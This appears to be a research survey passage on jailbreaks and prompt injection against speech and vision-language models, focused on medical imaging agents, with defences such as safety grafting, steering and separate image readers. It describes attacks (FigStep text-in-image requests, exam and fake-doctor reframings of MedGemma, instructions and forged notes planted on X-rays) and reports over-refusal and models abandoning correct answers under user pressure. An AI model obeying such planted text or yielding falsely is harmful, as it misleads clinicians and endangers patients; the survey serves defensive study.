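In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a condition under which a model's safety on text guarantees some safety on another kind of input. They studied models that accept speech, and compared written requests with the same requests read aloud by text-to-speech software. If the model's internal representations (the vectors it computes in its middle and late layers) are distributed similarly for written and spoken requests, it must give harmful answers to both at similar rates.

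Let P be the distribution of representations z for the written requests and Q the distribution for the spoken ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

KL(Q ‖ P) = the average of log(Q(z)/P(z)) over spoken requests

It is zero when the distributions are identical. If the rate of harmful answers to written requests is at most ε, and the divergence is at most D, then

harm rate for spoken requests ≤ ε + √(D/2)

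The proof is short.

1. Let h(z) be the probability of a harmful answer once the model has reached representation z. The harm rate is the average of h(z) under P for written requests and under Q for spoken ones. The function h is the same in both cases, because the same later layers produce the answer.
2. Since h(z) always lies between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of representations.
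3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL(Q ‖ P)/2), which is at most √(D/2). Adding this to ε gives the bound.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of written requests. With a divergence of 0.02, the bound is 0.01 + √0.01 = 0.11. With a divergence of 0.5, it is 0.01 + √0.25 = 0.51. So even a small divergence leaves room for eleven times as much harm, and a moderate one guarantees very little. To keep harm below 2%, the divergence would have to be no more than 0.0002. (These are ceilings, and the true rate may be far lower.)

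Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence for three kinds of jailbreak. It was 0.02, 0.22 and 3.33 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and above 3 for all three in InteractiveOmni, where the bound is uninformative. The low estimates may be too low because the researchers first compressed the representations to 15 dimensions, which can hide differences between two distributions but can't create them.

The "curse" in the title is that the same inequality also helps attackers. When the representations are close, a jailbreak that works in writing must also work in speech. Across five models, one set of persuasive jailbreaks scored 0.82 for harmfulness in writing and 0.70 in speech, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain harmful requests scored 0.04 in writing and 0.05 in speech, so the models' existing protection seems to have carried over too. Chen and colleagues did not test whether an added defence would also carry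 over.

The proof is for audio, but nothing in it depends on sound, so the result would also hold for images, with their own value of D. The result is harder to apply to images, though. A spoken sentence or a photographed page can be written out as text with the same content, but no sentence has the same content as an X-ray, so there is no text harm rate to start from.

Attackers can also break the premise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the audio signal could push its representation away from the text's, and changing an image's pixels could do the same. The bound also covers only the average over a set of requests, so one carefully made image could succeed every time even if the average across ordinary images is low.

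### Bringing images closer to text

If distance from text weakens refusals, reducing that distance should strengthen them. Yang and colleagues first compared a few open models and found a correlation of 0.71 between this distance and the share of unsafe answers, though with so few models the correlation could be due to chance.

Their training experiment is better evidence. While the connector was learning from captioned images, they added a penalty for the distance between image vectors and text vectors:

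total loss = captioning loss + α × average squared distance

where α keeps the penalty from swamping the captioning task. Across seven tests, the average share of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5 fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. The language model on its own, without images, gave unsafe answers 12.4% of the time, so the penalty recovered only about a seventh of what adding images had cost. It recovered more in MiniGPT-4, another old model, where the unsafe share fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks dropped by about a point or less.

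The penalty helped most when a harmful text request came with a related photograph (68.3% to 52.0%). It made almost no difference to FigStep, a jailbreak that prints the harmful request inside the image (59.0% to 58.8%), so the distance between vectors is probably not the main reason printed requests succeed.

In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the newer models Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL represent a harmful request more like a harmless one when the harmful content is in the picture than when it is in text. Their method computes the average difference between the two cases and uses it to correct the model's internal state when an input seems harmful. A small classifier also scores the candidates for each next word to make the model favour safe continuations.

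In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the FigStep attack's success rate fell from 35.2% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 12.6% to 0.6% on Qwen3-VL. Refusals of safe inputs also fell, from about 22% to between 11% and 15%. The effect on accuracy is less clear. On MM-Vet, a general benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL lost five points and Qwen3-VL gained nine, but the harmless examples the researchers used to analyse the models also came from MM-Vet. Their main comparison did not include adaptive attacks, and they did not test any medical model.

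### Do refusals of text and images use the same neurons?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the words from that of the image. They gave ten open VLMs harmful, harmless and neutral requests, each paired with different images. The neutral request asked for the steps of whatever activity the image showed, so only the image could make it harmful. The table gives the refusal rates for five of the models.

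| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful words in the image | Harmless request, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 | 17.4 |
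| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 | 3.5 |

Adding a harmful picture to a harmful request clearly weakened refusals in Qwen2.5-VL and GLM. It barely weakened them in most of the other models, and Gemma refused slightly more often. The test used requests that models reliably refuse in text, so results might differ for borderline requests.

When only the image was harmful, every model refused more often if the harm was in printed words than if it was in a picture. The models seem to recognise harm largely by reading it. Two things may explain why FigStep still succeeded with printed words. It also rewords the request as a list, and the older models in its tests may have been worse at connecting printed words with what they had learned to refuse.

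The last column shows over-refusal, since the user's request was harmless and unrelated to the picture. None of the pictures was medical. Clinical photographs of injuries or overdoses might cause the same refusals, and a hospital would need to test for this before using such a model in an emergency department.

Li and colleagues then looked for the individual neurons that cause the refusals. A neuron here is a single number that the model computes at one point in a layer. They picked out neurons whose values differed between harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. They set each neuron to its average value on safe requests and measured whether the model became less likely to refuse. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they silenced the ones they had found and searched again, for three rounds in total.

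The search found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model for text, less than 0.01% of the total, and between zero and nine for images. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful written requests by 43 percentage points on average, and lowered refusals by 20 points when only the picture was harmful. Silencing the image neurons had no consistent effect. So refusals of harmful pictures depend partly on the text neurons, and these models don't appear to have a separate, compact mechanism for images.

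Two other studies found that input types share more of their safety neurons. *SafeNexus* (2026) identified safety neurons separately for each type of input and kept those that appeared in every set. Disabling them weakened the model's defences across all the input types. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports a moderate overlap between the neurons for text and image risks, and some benefit from transferring them. These findings may differ from Li and colleagues' mostly because of method. Li and colleagues counted an image neuron only if changing it alone reduced refusals under a neutral request, a demanding test, and their own results show that text neurons also play a role for images.

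In some models, silencing the neurons mainly removed stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and had less effect on the decision to refuse. Even so, if refusal relies this heavily on so few neurons, further training for another purpose could easily damage it.

### Refusals lost in medical training

Concern about medical VLMs in particular goes back to 2024, when Huang and colleagues published attacks on them using malicious questions and questions that didn't match the image, such as asking about a brain scan while showing a chest X-ray. Later studies have reused their data.

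*The Forgotten Shield* (Zhao, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested two medical VLMs with 7 billion parameters, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision. Lingshu is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B further trained on medical data. Zhao and colleagues report that it was better at medicine than the original model but less safe, although nobody had trained it to be harmful. On HarmBench, a set of generally harmful requests, Lingshu answered safely 47.5% of the time when the requests were in text and 23.8% when FigStep put them in images.

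They restored the lost safety by "grafting" it back into the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

1. Take the general model that the medical developers started from, and train a copy of it on harmful examples until it stops refusing.
2. Subtract the copy's parameters from the original's. The difference represents what makes the original safe.
3. Subtract the original's parameters from the medical model's. This difference represents what medical training added.
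4. Remove any part of the safety difference that points in the same direction as the medical one, so that the two interfere less.
5. Add both back to the general model, using a search program to choose the amounts.

The result is

θ = θ₀ + αs + βm

where θ₀ holds the general model's parameters, s is the adjusted safety difference, m is the medical difference, and α and β are the amounts. The search matters a great deal. With three random choices of α and β, accuracy on a Chinese medical exam averaged 44%, compared with 75% after the search.

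Zhao and colleagues tried one version with a single pair of amounts for the whole model and another with a separate pair for each layer. The table shows the results for Lingshu. The safety rows give the percentage of harmful requests that got a safe answer, as judged by another model, and the last two rows give accuracy.

| Test | Original | One pair of amounts | A pair for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
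| General harm, in text | 47.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| General harm, FigStep | 23.8 | 96.8 | 100 |
| Medical harm, in text | 60.2 | 88.0 | 98.9 |
| Medical harm, FigStep | 34.7 | 78.9 | 99.3 |
| US medical exam questions | 63.5 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| Questions about radiology images | 67.4 | 66.3 | 58.1 |

With one pair of amounts, the graft restored most refusals, including refusals of requests printed in images, and lowered accuracy by about a point. The layer-by-layer version lost more than nine points on the radiology-image test, the only one of the eight accuracy tests that depends on pictures. Zhao and colleagues recommend this version for high-stakes medical use because it is safer, but it seems the wrong choice for an agent that reads X-rays.

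The paper also does not separately report how often models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused almost everything would score very well on the safety rows. The accuracy tests would reveal such an extreme case, but they use exam questions, which rarely look suspicious enough to trigger a refusal.

### A medical model with weak refusals in text

Text safety can carry over to images only if the model is already safe on text. Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, used text alone to test a small open medical model that also accepts images. Google's documentation says the model should not give, for example, exact doses, definitive diagnoses or prescriptions. Buskila wrote 250 questions asking for such things, phrased each one in six ways and ran each version three times, producing 4,500 answers.

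MedGemma gave the prohibited content 29.0% of the time when asked directly. Presenting the question as part of a medical exam raised this to 53.1%, and claiming that a doctor had already given the unsafe advice raised it to 43.7%. Bluntly ordering the model to answer made no significant difference. Similarly, in patient records, planted text that sounds legitimate gets past defences that stop crude commands.

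The results varied even more by topic. When asked directly, MedGemma gave a verdict on whether two drugs were safe together 87.3% of the time, but told users they could skip emergency care only 2.0% of the time. The supposed doctor's advice raised the second figure to 25.3%. In one case, the model endorsed staying at home after a seizure lasting more than five minutes.

These rates measure how often MedGemma broke the stated rules, not how often it did harm. For example, its sound advice to one user not to combine warfarin with ibuprofen counted as a violation. The rates also depend on the judge. Buskila used a language model as the main judge, and the strictest of the three judges put the rate for every phrasing at 11% or less. With all three judges, the exam framing had the highest violation rate or close to it.

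### Teaching refusal with examples

A hospital that can't retrain its model can put examples of good behaviour in the prompt. *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2025) tested this on two versions of LLaVA-Med, an older medical VLM. Language models wrote the examples, each a harmful question about a medical image followed by a refusal. The examples were text, but the researchers tested them on questions about 660 images from Huang and colleagues (2024), including CT scans, X-rays and photographs of skin.

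Attack success here is the percentage of harmful questions to which the answer contained no refusal phrase.

| Examples in the prompt | Attack success, version 1 | Harmless questions refused, version 1 | Attack success, version 1.5 | Harmless questions refused, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 2.1 | 61.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 30.6 | 44.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 42.6 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 4.7 |
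| 16 | 32.6 | 6.3 | 47.3 | 4.7 |

Written examples can therefore change how a model handles questions about images, but they may also make it refuse many harmless ones. With two examples, version 1 refused almost a third of harmless clinical questions, which is too many for hospital use. Version 1.5 refused few harmless questions at any setting, but it still answered more than 40% of the harmful ones.

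Xue and colleagues found that over-refusal shrinks as the number of examples grows. In version 1, the gap between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions rose from 25 points without examples to 66 with eight, then fell to 61 with sixteen. Beyond eight, the model was mostly refusing fewer questions of both kinds rather than distinguishing them better. When only a few examples fit in the prompt, Xue and colleagues suggest including harmless questions with helpful answers. This gives a hospital some control over the balance, but it still has to decide how many refused clinical questions it can tolerate.

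### Ignoring instructions in images

Stronger refusals would not stop a model from following instructions in small print on an X-ray. Training text models to ignore embedded instructions had given medical agents little protection and made them much less accurate. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the model's internal state while it is answering.

They first showed Qwen2-VL-7B, now superseded, images with a planted instruction. They paired each with either the answer the user wanted or the one the attacker wanted, and recorded the model's internal state. A simple linear classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space that runs from following the attacker to following the user, and they adjusted it to do as little damage as possible to ordinary answers. ARGUS then works in three steps:

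1. In the model's early layers, a classifier judges whether the input contains a planted instruction. If it finds none, the model answers as usual.
2. Otherwise, in the middle layers, ARGUS replaces the internal state a with a + λv for each word of the answer. Here v is the direction towards following the user, and λ is the strength of the push.
3. In the late layers, another classifier checks whether the model is still following the attacker. If so, the user gets a refusal.

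The table compares ARGUS with other defences on images. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Planted instruction carried out | User's question answered correctly, attacked images | User's question answered correctly, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 30.9 | 49.6 |
| General warning about injections | 10.7 | 38.2 | 42.7 |
| Order to ignore instructions in the image | 31.5 | 24.5 | 49.4 |
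| Random noise | 7.6 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Erasing the planted text with an image editor | 0.0 | 48.5 | 49.3 |
| Training the model to prefer the user's instruction | 2.3 | 41.1 | 40.7 |
| ARGUS | 0.1 | 46.3 | 49.6 |

Training worked well against the attack but lowered the score on clean images by almost nine points, a problem much like the one seen in text. The comparison doesn't separate training on text from training on images, so we can't tell whether a model trained only on text would also have resisted the attack. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the image made the attack more effective, perhaps because it drew attention to them.

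Erasing the text did slightly better than ARGUS but took about 13 seconds per image, compared with ARGUS's 3 milliseconds. The text was also easy to erase because it had been planted on a white strip beside the picture. Erasing text printed across a lung could remove part of the lung from the image.

Like AVERT, ARGUS can't protect commercial models that a hospital uses over the internet. Without its final check, 4.3% of attacks succeeded, so ARGUS stops some attacks only by refusing to answer.

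The test attack was also easier to defend against than a medical one would be. Lu and colleagues used only one type of planted instruction, which told the model to print random text, and that is easy to tell apart from answering the user's question. A model that obeys an instruction to report clear lungs still produces a chest X-ray report, just as the user asked, so it might be much harder for the classifier to separate obeying the planted instruction from answering the user. A false label such as "benign" contains no instruction, so the classifier has no such difference to detect.

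## Can a model check a claim against an image as it checks one against written findings?

Models are often worse at checking a claim against an image than against written findings. When researchers planted a false claim in models' reasoning about everyday photographs, the models corrected it about half the time from the photograph, but 86% of the time from a written description containing the same fact. This is a problem for the checking method that worked best on written records, because it compares each judgement with the patient's findings and needs those findings in words. A model has to interpret an X-ray before it can compare a judgement with it.

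### The four steps applied to an X-ray

The original method labels sentences as findings or judgements, screens the judgements, checks them against the findings, and decides again without those that fail. Checking was already the weakest step when all the evidence was text. In records where the system had followed planted text, Sakib and colleagues found that the labelling step marked the text as a judgement 97% of the time and the screening step passed it on 96% of the time, but the checker rejected it only 87% of the time.

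Nobody appears to have tried the method on medical images, so what follows is an illustration based on the transferred X-ray. The labelling model reads sentences, and an X-ray has none. The simplest adaptation is to have a VLM describe the image and add the description to the findings. If F is the set of written findings, x the image and D the model that describes it, the checker compares each judgement with

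F ∪ D(x)

instead of with F alone. The difficulty is that D(x) looks like a finding. "No focal lesion in the right upper lung" reads the same whether a radiologist or a model wrote it, and the labelling instructions count imaging results as findings. But the sentence is a model's judgement about some pixels, and the method never checks it.

An attacker could falsify either the text or the image. In the false-note case, the X-ray is intact and shows a nodule, but the attacker adds a note saying that a specialist has reviewed the film and considers the nodule an overlapping rib that needs no follow-up. In the altered-film case, the attacker paints out the nodule, but the referral letter is honest and says that the referring doctor suspects a tumour and wants an urgent CT scan.

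| Step | False note, intact X-ray | Honest letter, altered X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image (new) | May fail, because the model misses the nodule or the note influences its description | Fails, because the model accurately describes a film without a nodule |
| Label | Treats the note as a judgement, but treats the description as a finding even if it is wrong | Treats the false description as a finding and the doctor's suspicion as a judgement |
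| Screen | Sends the note to the checker if it supports the agent's answer | Depends on the agent's first answer |
| Check | Works only if the description mentions the nodule | May reject the doctor's suspicion, because the film seems to contradict it |
| Decide again | The agent reads the intact X-ray without the note | The agent may have lost its only warning |

In the false-note case, the checker relies on the VLM's description of the film to judge the note. If the VLM has read the note before describing the film, the note can shape that description. In written records, planted text succeeded far more often when it was part of the checker's evidence.

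In the altered-film case, the outcome depends on the agent's first answer. If it reported clear lungs, nothing in the letter supports that answer, so the screening step ends the process and leaves the wrong answer in place. If the agent trusted the letter and recommended a CT scan, the screening step sends the doctor's suspicion to the checker, which compares it with "no focal lesion" and may well delete it. If that happens, the agent decides again from the altered film, and the defence has helped the attack succeed.

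The letter might instead report the nodule as a finding, with its size and position. The labelling step would keep that sentence, and the findings would then include both the presence and the absence of a nodule. The method has no step for handling contradictory findings.

### False notes beside real X-rays

Several studies have tested the situation in the false-note case, though without the checking method. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) used 240 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and chose a plausible but wrong alternative. Models had to pick one of 12 labels, first from the X-ray alone and then with extra material that was either true or pointed to the wrong finding. *MC-CXR* counted only the X-rays that a model had labelled correctly from the image alone.

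The tests covered seven open models (InternVL3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B, Phi-4-multimodal and the medical models MedGemma 1.5 4B and NV-Reason-CXR-3B) and three commercial models that now have successors (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The table gives average percentages across the ten.

| Added material | Correct answers that changed, true version | Correct answers that changed, false version | Share of the latter that matched the false suggestion |
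|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Earlier report | 28.1 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Reason for the examination | 31.3 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier X-ray (false version: another patient's) | 29.2 | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| Arrow on the X-ray (false version: wrong place) | 42.4 | 61.7 | 16.5 |

A false preliminary note overturned almost four in five correct answers, usually in favour of the finding it suggested. Misleading images also changed many answers, but seldom to the finding the researchers intended. An attacker who swaps the earlier X-ray might therefore be able to change a model's answer without controlling what it changes to.

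Some of these changes are just instability, since a true reason for the examination also changed 31% of correct answers, and a false one changed only 14 percentage points more. The models were also very poor at the task, labelling between 8% and 36% of the X-rays correctly on their own, when random guessing would score 8%. Some of their correct answers were therefore probably lucky guesses, which a false note could overturn and a true one could preserve. The results show that the note largely controls the answer, but they don't show whether a model would abandon something it had seen clearly.

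### Correcting a false thought

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) dealt with this problem by using only questions that the model could already answer. They wrote 3,000 items, none of them medical: 1,000 about everyday photographs from the GQA dataset, 1,000 about charts and 1,000 mathematics problems shown as pictures.

The models in the study write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers began that reasoning with one false sentence, such as the wrong colour for a bathroom wall, and let the model continue with the image still available. They counted an item only if the model answered it correctly both unaided and when its reasoning began with the true sentence. When the opening was a control sentence that contained no facts, the models still answered 94% of the GQA items correctly.

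With the false sentence, the average fell to 50%. In 46% of cases, the model gave the answer that the false sentence implied. Lyu and colleagues then replaced each image with a text that contained the same fact among other details. The table shows how often each model answered correctly despite the false sentence, on GQA items that it could answer both from the image and from the text.

| Model | From the image | From text |
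|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59% | 52% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58% | 92% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 58% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54% | 83% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 95% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20% | 88% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16% | 61% |
| Average | 50% | 86% |

Text had an average advantage of 35.5 percentage points, although Qwen3.6-35B did slightly better with the image. The advantage was only 9.2 points on charts and 8.6 on mathematics. Charts and equations contain printed values that contradict a false one, whereas in a photograph a blue wall is as plausible as a green one. An X-ray is probably more like the photographs, since lungs with and without a nodule are both plausible.

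Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the result. A model corrected the false sentence only 47.5% of the time even on GQA items that it answered with more than 99% probability without that sentence. Models that adopted the false claim still attended to the object in question, but their reasoning almost never contained any doubt about the claim.

All ten models also corrected the false sentence less often on GQA when it began with "Looking at the image". A model's description of an X-ray similarly implies that the model has looked at the image, so a mistake in the description may be especially hard for that model to correct later.

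Moving the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's message raised Kimi-VL-A3B's correction rate from 17% to 64% but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 84% to 37%. Giving a description to a fresh copy of the model might therefore help some systems and harm others.

Larger models did only somewhat better. In the Qwen3.5 family, the correction rate from images rose from 37% with 4 billion parameters to 50% with 35 billion. The 4-billion model's rate from text was already 89%. The study didn't include the leading commercial models.

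### Recognising a forgery and yielding to it

A model may reject a false document and still adopt its answer. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 400 yes/no questions about real CT, MRI and X-ray images. It tested four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma-4B.

If a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten turns. In half of the conversations, the user also attached an image of a forged prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field. The user claimed a different level of authority in each of three scripts, from none to that of a hospital review board. The researchers ran all of these conditions with and without a statement in the system prompt that the documents were synthetic. There were 19,200 conversations in total, and the real scan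 remained available throughout each one.

Without that statement, the models abandoned 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers, ranging from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B. These figures cover conversations with and without the prescription, so much of the effect came from the user's insistence alone.

The prescription itself had opposite effects on two of the models. With the script that claimed no authority, it increased the share of correct answers abandoned by Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.9% to 89.6%. With the script that cited specialists, it reduced the share for Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9%.

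Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the prescription prompts Qwen3-VL-8B to re-examine the image. They also cite questions that the model had first answered incorrectly. When the user and the prescription both agreed with its wrong answer, the model switched to the correct one 70% of the time, compared with 47% without the prescription. But the prescription always gave the wrong answer to a yes/no question, so a model that responded to it by choosing the opposite answer would have produced the same pattern without re-examining the image.

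In 915 of the 3,232 conversations with a prescription and no statement about synthetic documents, a model rejected the prescription while still giving the correct answer. In 40% of these, the model later adopted the wrong answer. The rate was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Sometimes a model rejected the prescription and adopted the wrong answer in the same reply. For example, when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given a CT scan showing two kidneys and a prescription that contradicted the scan, it replied that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, and then changed its answer to "No".

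This supports deleting a judgement that fails the check, as the original method does, so that the system doesn't have to ignore text it has already identified as false. In these conversations, the forged prescription remained after the model had rejected it. Nobody has tested whether deleting it would have protected the answer, and deletion would not have removed the user's repeated demands.

Warning the models that the documents were synthetic had mixed effects. It lowered the share of answers that Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned from 77.8% to 47.3% under the specialist script without a prescription. But it raised the share for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 89.4% to 99.6% under the script that claimed no authority, with a prescription. The warning also included a statement that no answer would affect real care, which may have made agreeing seem harmless.

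The prescription was a crude template with placeholder names, so models might reject a realistic forgery less often. The user was also the attacker, whereas someone who plants a note in a transferred patient's file never talks to the agent.

### What decides which source wins

Some medical results suggest that models favour text over images. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked eight models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal, using a balanced set of 1,000 cases. They then swapped in either the text or the image from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The table shows accuracy for three of the models, the first two of which have been superseded.

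| Model | Both genuine | False text | False image | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 28% | 72% | 81% | – |

The swapped-image experiment comes closest to testing the altered-film case. When the text was accurate, swapping the image barely affected the answers, but only because the models made so little use of the image. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did as well from the text alone as from the text and image together. This reliance on text protects against an altered film, but it also makes a false note so dangerous.

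This doesn't mean that models have a fixed preference for text. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) explain the outcome with a simple formula. Suppose that the text supports one answer and the image another. Let s be the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the text's answer. Then, approximately,

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

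Here e_T and e_V measure how far the text alone and the image alone move the model towards the text's answer, so e_V is normally negative. β_T and β_V are the weights the model gives to the text and the image, and π₀ is its leaning before it receives either. The model follows the text when s is positive.

In an invented example of the false-note case, the note is strong evidence for clear lungs (e_T = 3) and a faint nodule is weak evidence against them (e_V = −1). The model weights images more heavily than text (β_V = 1 and β_T = 0.6) and has no prior leaning. Then s = 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, which gives the note's answer a probability of 69%. If the image instead shows a large, obvious mass (e_V = −3), s = −1.2 and the probability drops to 23%. So a model can trust images more than text and still follow the text when the text is clearer.

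The researchers fitted the formula to four small open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash), using 2,765 conflicts between non-medical images and passages. They fitted the weights on inputs where they had spoiled at most one source, by blurring the image or scrambling words. When they spoiled both, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation. On clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted images more heavily, but Qwen3.5-4B still favoured the text on one of the three datasets. The chest X-ray results fit this account, since GPT-5 got more from the text alone than from the image alone.

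Object-counting experiments give similar evidence. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers asked three older models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models usually gave the true number for two to four objects. Above four, they accepted the false number increasingly often, up to 80–90% of the time, and were less sure of their own count. The link between lower confidence and accepting the false number was only moderate in two models and weak in the third. It also fits poorly with Lyu and colleagues' finding that near-certainty gave no protection, though in their study the false claim was in the model's own reasoning rather than in the request.

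The task also affects how a model weighs an image against text. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, then made one of them harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of six open models shifted more when the text became less legible than when the image did. On 229 conflicts between a chart and a written report, all six shifted more when the chart was degraded, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, both since superseded. A hospital therefore can't assume that a test on scanned documents will predict how a model weighs an X-ray against a letter.

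Even the order of the inputs can change the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, paired 480 photographs with false descriptions and changed only which came first. Putting the image after the text raised the share of answers that followed the image by 12 to 28 percentage points in three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Idefics3-8B and Pixtral-12B). On half of the photographs, most answers followed the image in either order (62–70% when it came first and 76–95% when it came last), which is hard to reconcile with any rule that models always follow the text.

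Telling the models to prioritise the image did not remove the effect of the order of the image and text. The position of the instructions also mattered. In one test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, moving the image to the end made the model follow it 28.6 points less often when the instructions moved with the text, but 9.5 points more often when the instructions stayed at the start. In a medical agent, the order may depend on which tool returns first, so a developer would need to set a fixed order.

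### Describing the image before reading the notes

A system could stop a written note from influencing the description by making two separate calls. The VLM would first describe the X-ray without access to any of the record, and the checker would then compare the notes with that description. In the notation above, this guarantees that the checker receives D(x) rather than D(x, r), where r is the record. No one seems to have tested this against planted notes.

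An instruction to rely on the image is a weaker measure, because the model still reads everything at once. Lee and colleagues tried two such instructions on 73 X-rays that GPT-5.5 had labelled correctly. Under the ordinary prompt, a false preliminary note changed 76.7% of answers. Naming the image as the primary evidence made no clear difference (75.3%), but telling the model to prefer the image when it disagreed with the note reduced the figure to 41.1%. The researchers didn't repeat the test with true notes, so the instruction may just have made the model ignore notes in general.

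Separate calls would leave two other problems. The describing model would still read any false text in the image itself, and false readouts on surgical video corrupted models' descriptions as well as their verdicts. The description may also be wrong without any attack. From images alone, GPT-5 correctly classified only 67% of chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, where guessing would score 50%. A checker that relied only on such descriptions would reject about one true note in three and accept about one false note in three.

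A model asked to describe an image may not base its description on the image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) proposes that a model describe the visible features of a skin lesion before diagnosing it. But it also found that when researchers masked the lesion in a melanoma image, the model tended to give a generic explanation for a different skin cancer.

### Asking about one finding at a time

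A narrow question such as "Is there a nodule in either lung?" leaves less room for a vague description that omits the nodule, and it gives the checker a definite answer to compare with the note. No one appears to have tested this against planted notes.

In the counting experiments, the models counted the objects correctly when asked how many there were, but went wrong when the request contained a false number. This suggests that the questions used to check a claim should come from a fixed list rather than from the note under suspicion. "Describe the overlapping rib" would repeat the attacker's claim to the model that is supposed to check it. However, a fixed list can't cover every rare finding that an honest specialist might mention.

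### Training a model to check

Lyu and colleagues tried three ways of making models check their own reasoning against the image. One, strengthening the models' attention to the image, hardly helped, which makes sense if they were already attending to it. Another, adding a sentence that told the model to check the claim against the image, raised correction rates on photographs by 2 to 15 points but also made some models less likely to accept true statements. On charts, Qwen3.6-35B kept the correct answer in only 80% of cases where its reasoning started with a true sentence.

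Training worked best. The researchers fine-tuned two models on examples in which the reasoning starts with a false statement, checks it against the image and reaches the right answer. The correction rate across the three kinds of task rose from 61.1% to 88.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70.3% to 85.2% for MiMo-VL-7B. When the models were trained on the same questions with true statements, the rates were 69.6% and 58.8%, so the improvement came from the examples of correction. It carried over to false statements in a wording not used in training, but whether it would carry over to X-rays is unknown.

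Disabling a few attention heads can also help. In the counting study, switching off three to ten heads cut the share of answers that repeated the false number from 43–64% to 1–10%, with little effect on general test scores. The heads appear to belong to the language model rather than the visual system, since two VLMs built on the same language model shared half of them.

Both repairs require access to the model's internals. They also make the model rely more on the image, which helps when a note is false but removes protection when the image is false.

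### Using a separate reader

The checker can instead get its visual evidence from a model that never reads text. Researchers have tested this repair more directly on medical images than the others. In RAD-LINTER, which Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) present in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, an image classifier scores each of nine findings. A small language model (1.5 billion parameters) then compares the scores with a report and flags disagreements, such as a high score for a finding the report denies or a low score for one it affirms.

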